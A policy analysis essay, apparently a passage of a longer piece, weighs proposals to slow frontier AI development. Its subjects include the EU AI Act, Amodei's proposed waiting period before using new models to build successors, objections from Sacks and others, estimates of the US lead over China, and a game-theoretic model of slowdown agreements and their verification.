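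Even in this form, the principle doesn't settle the choice when both options could lead to catastrophe. Amodei rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Someone who fears that as much as losing control of AI can't choose by avoiding the worst case. They have to ask which outcome is more likely and how much a delay would change its probability.

### From the AI Act to a ban

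The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of precaution. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, suppliers must show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it, though most may do the assessment themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but they don't need permission to train or release a model. The law is therefore stricter about a program that screens job applicants than about the frontier model it may run on.

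The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and lawmakers have since moved the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay mostly helps firms that build or use ordinary applications, where Alexander expects regulation to do the most damage. His example is a 2024 Colorado law under which schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess it for discrimination every year. He argues that because China hopes to win on applications, such rules would hurt the United States more than tests that only a handful of giant companies have to run.

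Europe had already fallen behind American developers when the EU AI Act took effect, so the Act is a poor test of whether precaution makes a country lose its lead. It may still have slowed the use of AI. McBride and Thierer (2025) write in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that EU technology rules have led numerous companies to withhold models from European consumers.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a much stricter statement. It calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. This is the strong principle applied only to one catastrophic technology, as the reply to Sunstein recommends. The conditions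 have no deadline, and it is unclear who would decide that scientists agree. Two left-wing members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked for less. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this restraint explains why so many senior people signed. By one count, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9%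 of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for decades, criticized the letter for playing down the danger of extinction.

Amodei's November plan lies between the letter and a ban. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside tests and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.

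Anthropic has voluntarily begun following parts of this plan, with a wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either step. Investors don't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless.

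David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that only big companies can afford the fixed costs. The arithmetic supports this, since a $25 million testing programme is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run but a quarter of the budget for a $100 million model. But Amodei's plan is for frontier companies, so a start-up that adapts a small model should escape most of it. VandeHei and Allen note, however, that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. If Congress extended the law to those models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

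Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and Sacks has called losing control of AI a legitimate worry. His other argument is about speed. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August he compared testing before release to queueing for a driving licence, and predicted that China would win if American models had to wait for approval as new drugs do. Drug approvals take years, whereas the wait Amodei proposes would initially be two or three months.

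### Ninety days against a lead of months

A 90-day wait can delay progress by more than 90 days because it applies to each major new model. Lifland (2026) estimates the total effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project.

| Required wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
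|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. By contrast, the six-week postponement of Anthropic's training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

Epoch AI estimates that China is seven months behind the United States on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Amodei thinks the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China kept its present speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to five months by the time AI could do all AI research, and to between two and three and a half months by the time it could do nearly all office work. The United States would still be ahead, but with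 little room for another mistake. A lead that started at six months could shrink to one month.

ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too, because part of its speed comes from following the United States. Chinese labs train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already paid to test. Without this help, they might be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies delayed each model by an extra six months, Chinese labs would have about six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

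That argument works for delayed releases but less well for Amodei's wait, which restricts only how a company uses its own model for research. The company could still sell the model immediately, and a Chinese lab could start learning from it while the American researchers were waiting. Anthropic says its latest defences may have reduced the data that such labs collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects the labs to find ways around them. The wait would therefore set the United States back less if companies also released their models later. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which companies develop models quickly in the laboratory but test them thoroughly before sale, as with new medicines.

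So the United States could probably wait two or three months on its own without losing its lead, but a delay that short may not make AI much safer. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even one year is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

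### What regulation did to French firms

If regulation makes companies less inventive, its harm goes beyond the delays it causes. The most careful evidence comes from French labour law, which requires firms that reach 50 employees to set up a works council, share profits with their staff and meet other obligations. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study how such obligations affect innovation, measured mainly by patents.

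The economists found that the share of innovative firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. Most firms patented more when their export markets suddenly grew, but the increase was much smaller among firms just below the threshold, presumably because a successful invention would have made them grow past it. Using a model fitted to these data, they calculated that the rules reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5% to 6%. The loss was mostly in small improvements. Firms close to the threshold were about as likely as before to attempt a radical invention, which can be worth the extra costs.

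There are good reasons not to apply that percentage to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above any such threshold and won't stay small to avoid a test. The French rules protect employees, whereas a safety rule could prevent accidents that would themselves hold back innovation. If the finding about radical inventions did apply to AI, rules would do less harm to breakthroughs than to routine improvements. The study also doesn't measure whether France lost ground to other countries.

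The mechanism could still matter for smaller AI companies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a developer near that limit has a reason to stay below it. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a closer parallel because it regulates digital products. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of those never released might have become popular. This evidence supports Sacks's view of start-ups more than his prediction about China.

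### When slowing alone is a mistake

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies and countries as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

Suppose a country gains 5 by getting ahead and loses 5 by falling behind. Each country that races also creates a risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both, which lowers the expected result for each by 3. The numbers are illustrative. The American result comes first in each cell.

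| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

If China races, the United States gets −6 by racing and −8 by slowing. If China slows, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and so does China. If both race, they get −6 each, but if both slowed, they would get 0 each.

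Racing is the better choice for a country whenever the value of the lead (g) is greater than the expected harm the country does to itself by racing (c). If c were 7 instead of 3, the United States would get −14 by joining a Chinese race and −12 by staying out, so it should slow down even if China does not. People who think a loss of control is likely can therefore favour stopping first without being naive about China. Someone who puts c near zero will see no reason to slow down.

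The table also leaves out that the United States starts ahead. With a seven-month lead, a two-month wait still leaves the country ahead, so it avoids most of the loss in the upper right cell. The loss from slowing unilaterally becomes large once the delay approaches the length of the lead.

An agreement changes the choice if each side can detect cheating. Suppose that both countries have promised to slow down and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, after which the other side races too. Cheating then brings 2 × (1 − q) − 6 × q, or 2 − 8q. That is worse than the 0 from keeping the promise as soon as q is above 25%. In general, the agreement holds when

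q > (g − c) / (g + c)

Inspection therefore has to work better when the two governments see less danger, though it doesn't have to be perfect. With c at 1, inspectors would have to catch two out of three cheats, and catch them before they gain a lead that the other side can't close.

McBride and Thierer doubt that any of this is possible. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials, but AI inspectors would need to see models, data and code that no government wants to show a rival. They expect authoritarian states to cheat and the United States to lose its lead by complying. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work for MIRI, are more hopeful. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want governments to build an international "off switch", mainly by monitoring specialized chips, before halting frontier development. Training a frontier model still takes many thousands of advanced chips, which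 are hard to hide. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this could change, and McBride and Thierer think it is already changing fast. If so, inspection will get harder, and even people who don't want a slowdown yet have a reason to support developing the tools now, as the employees asked in July.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in an agreement. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate. But the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. The two governments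 could use it to warn each other of an accident, but not to check each other's data centres.
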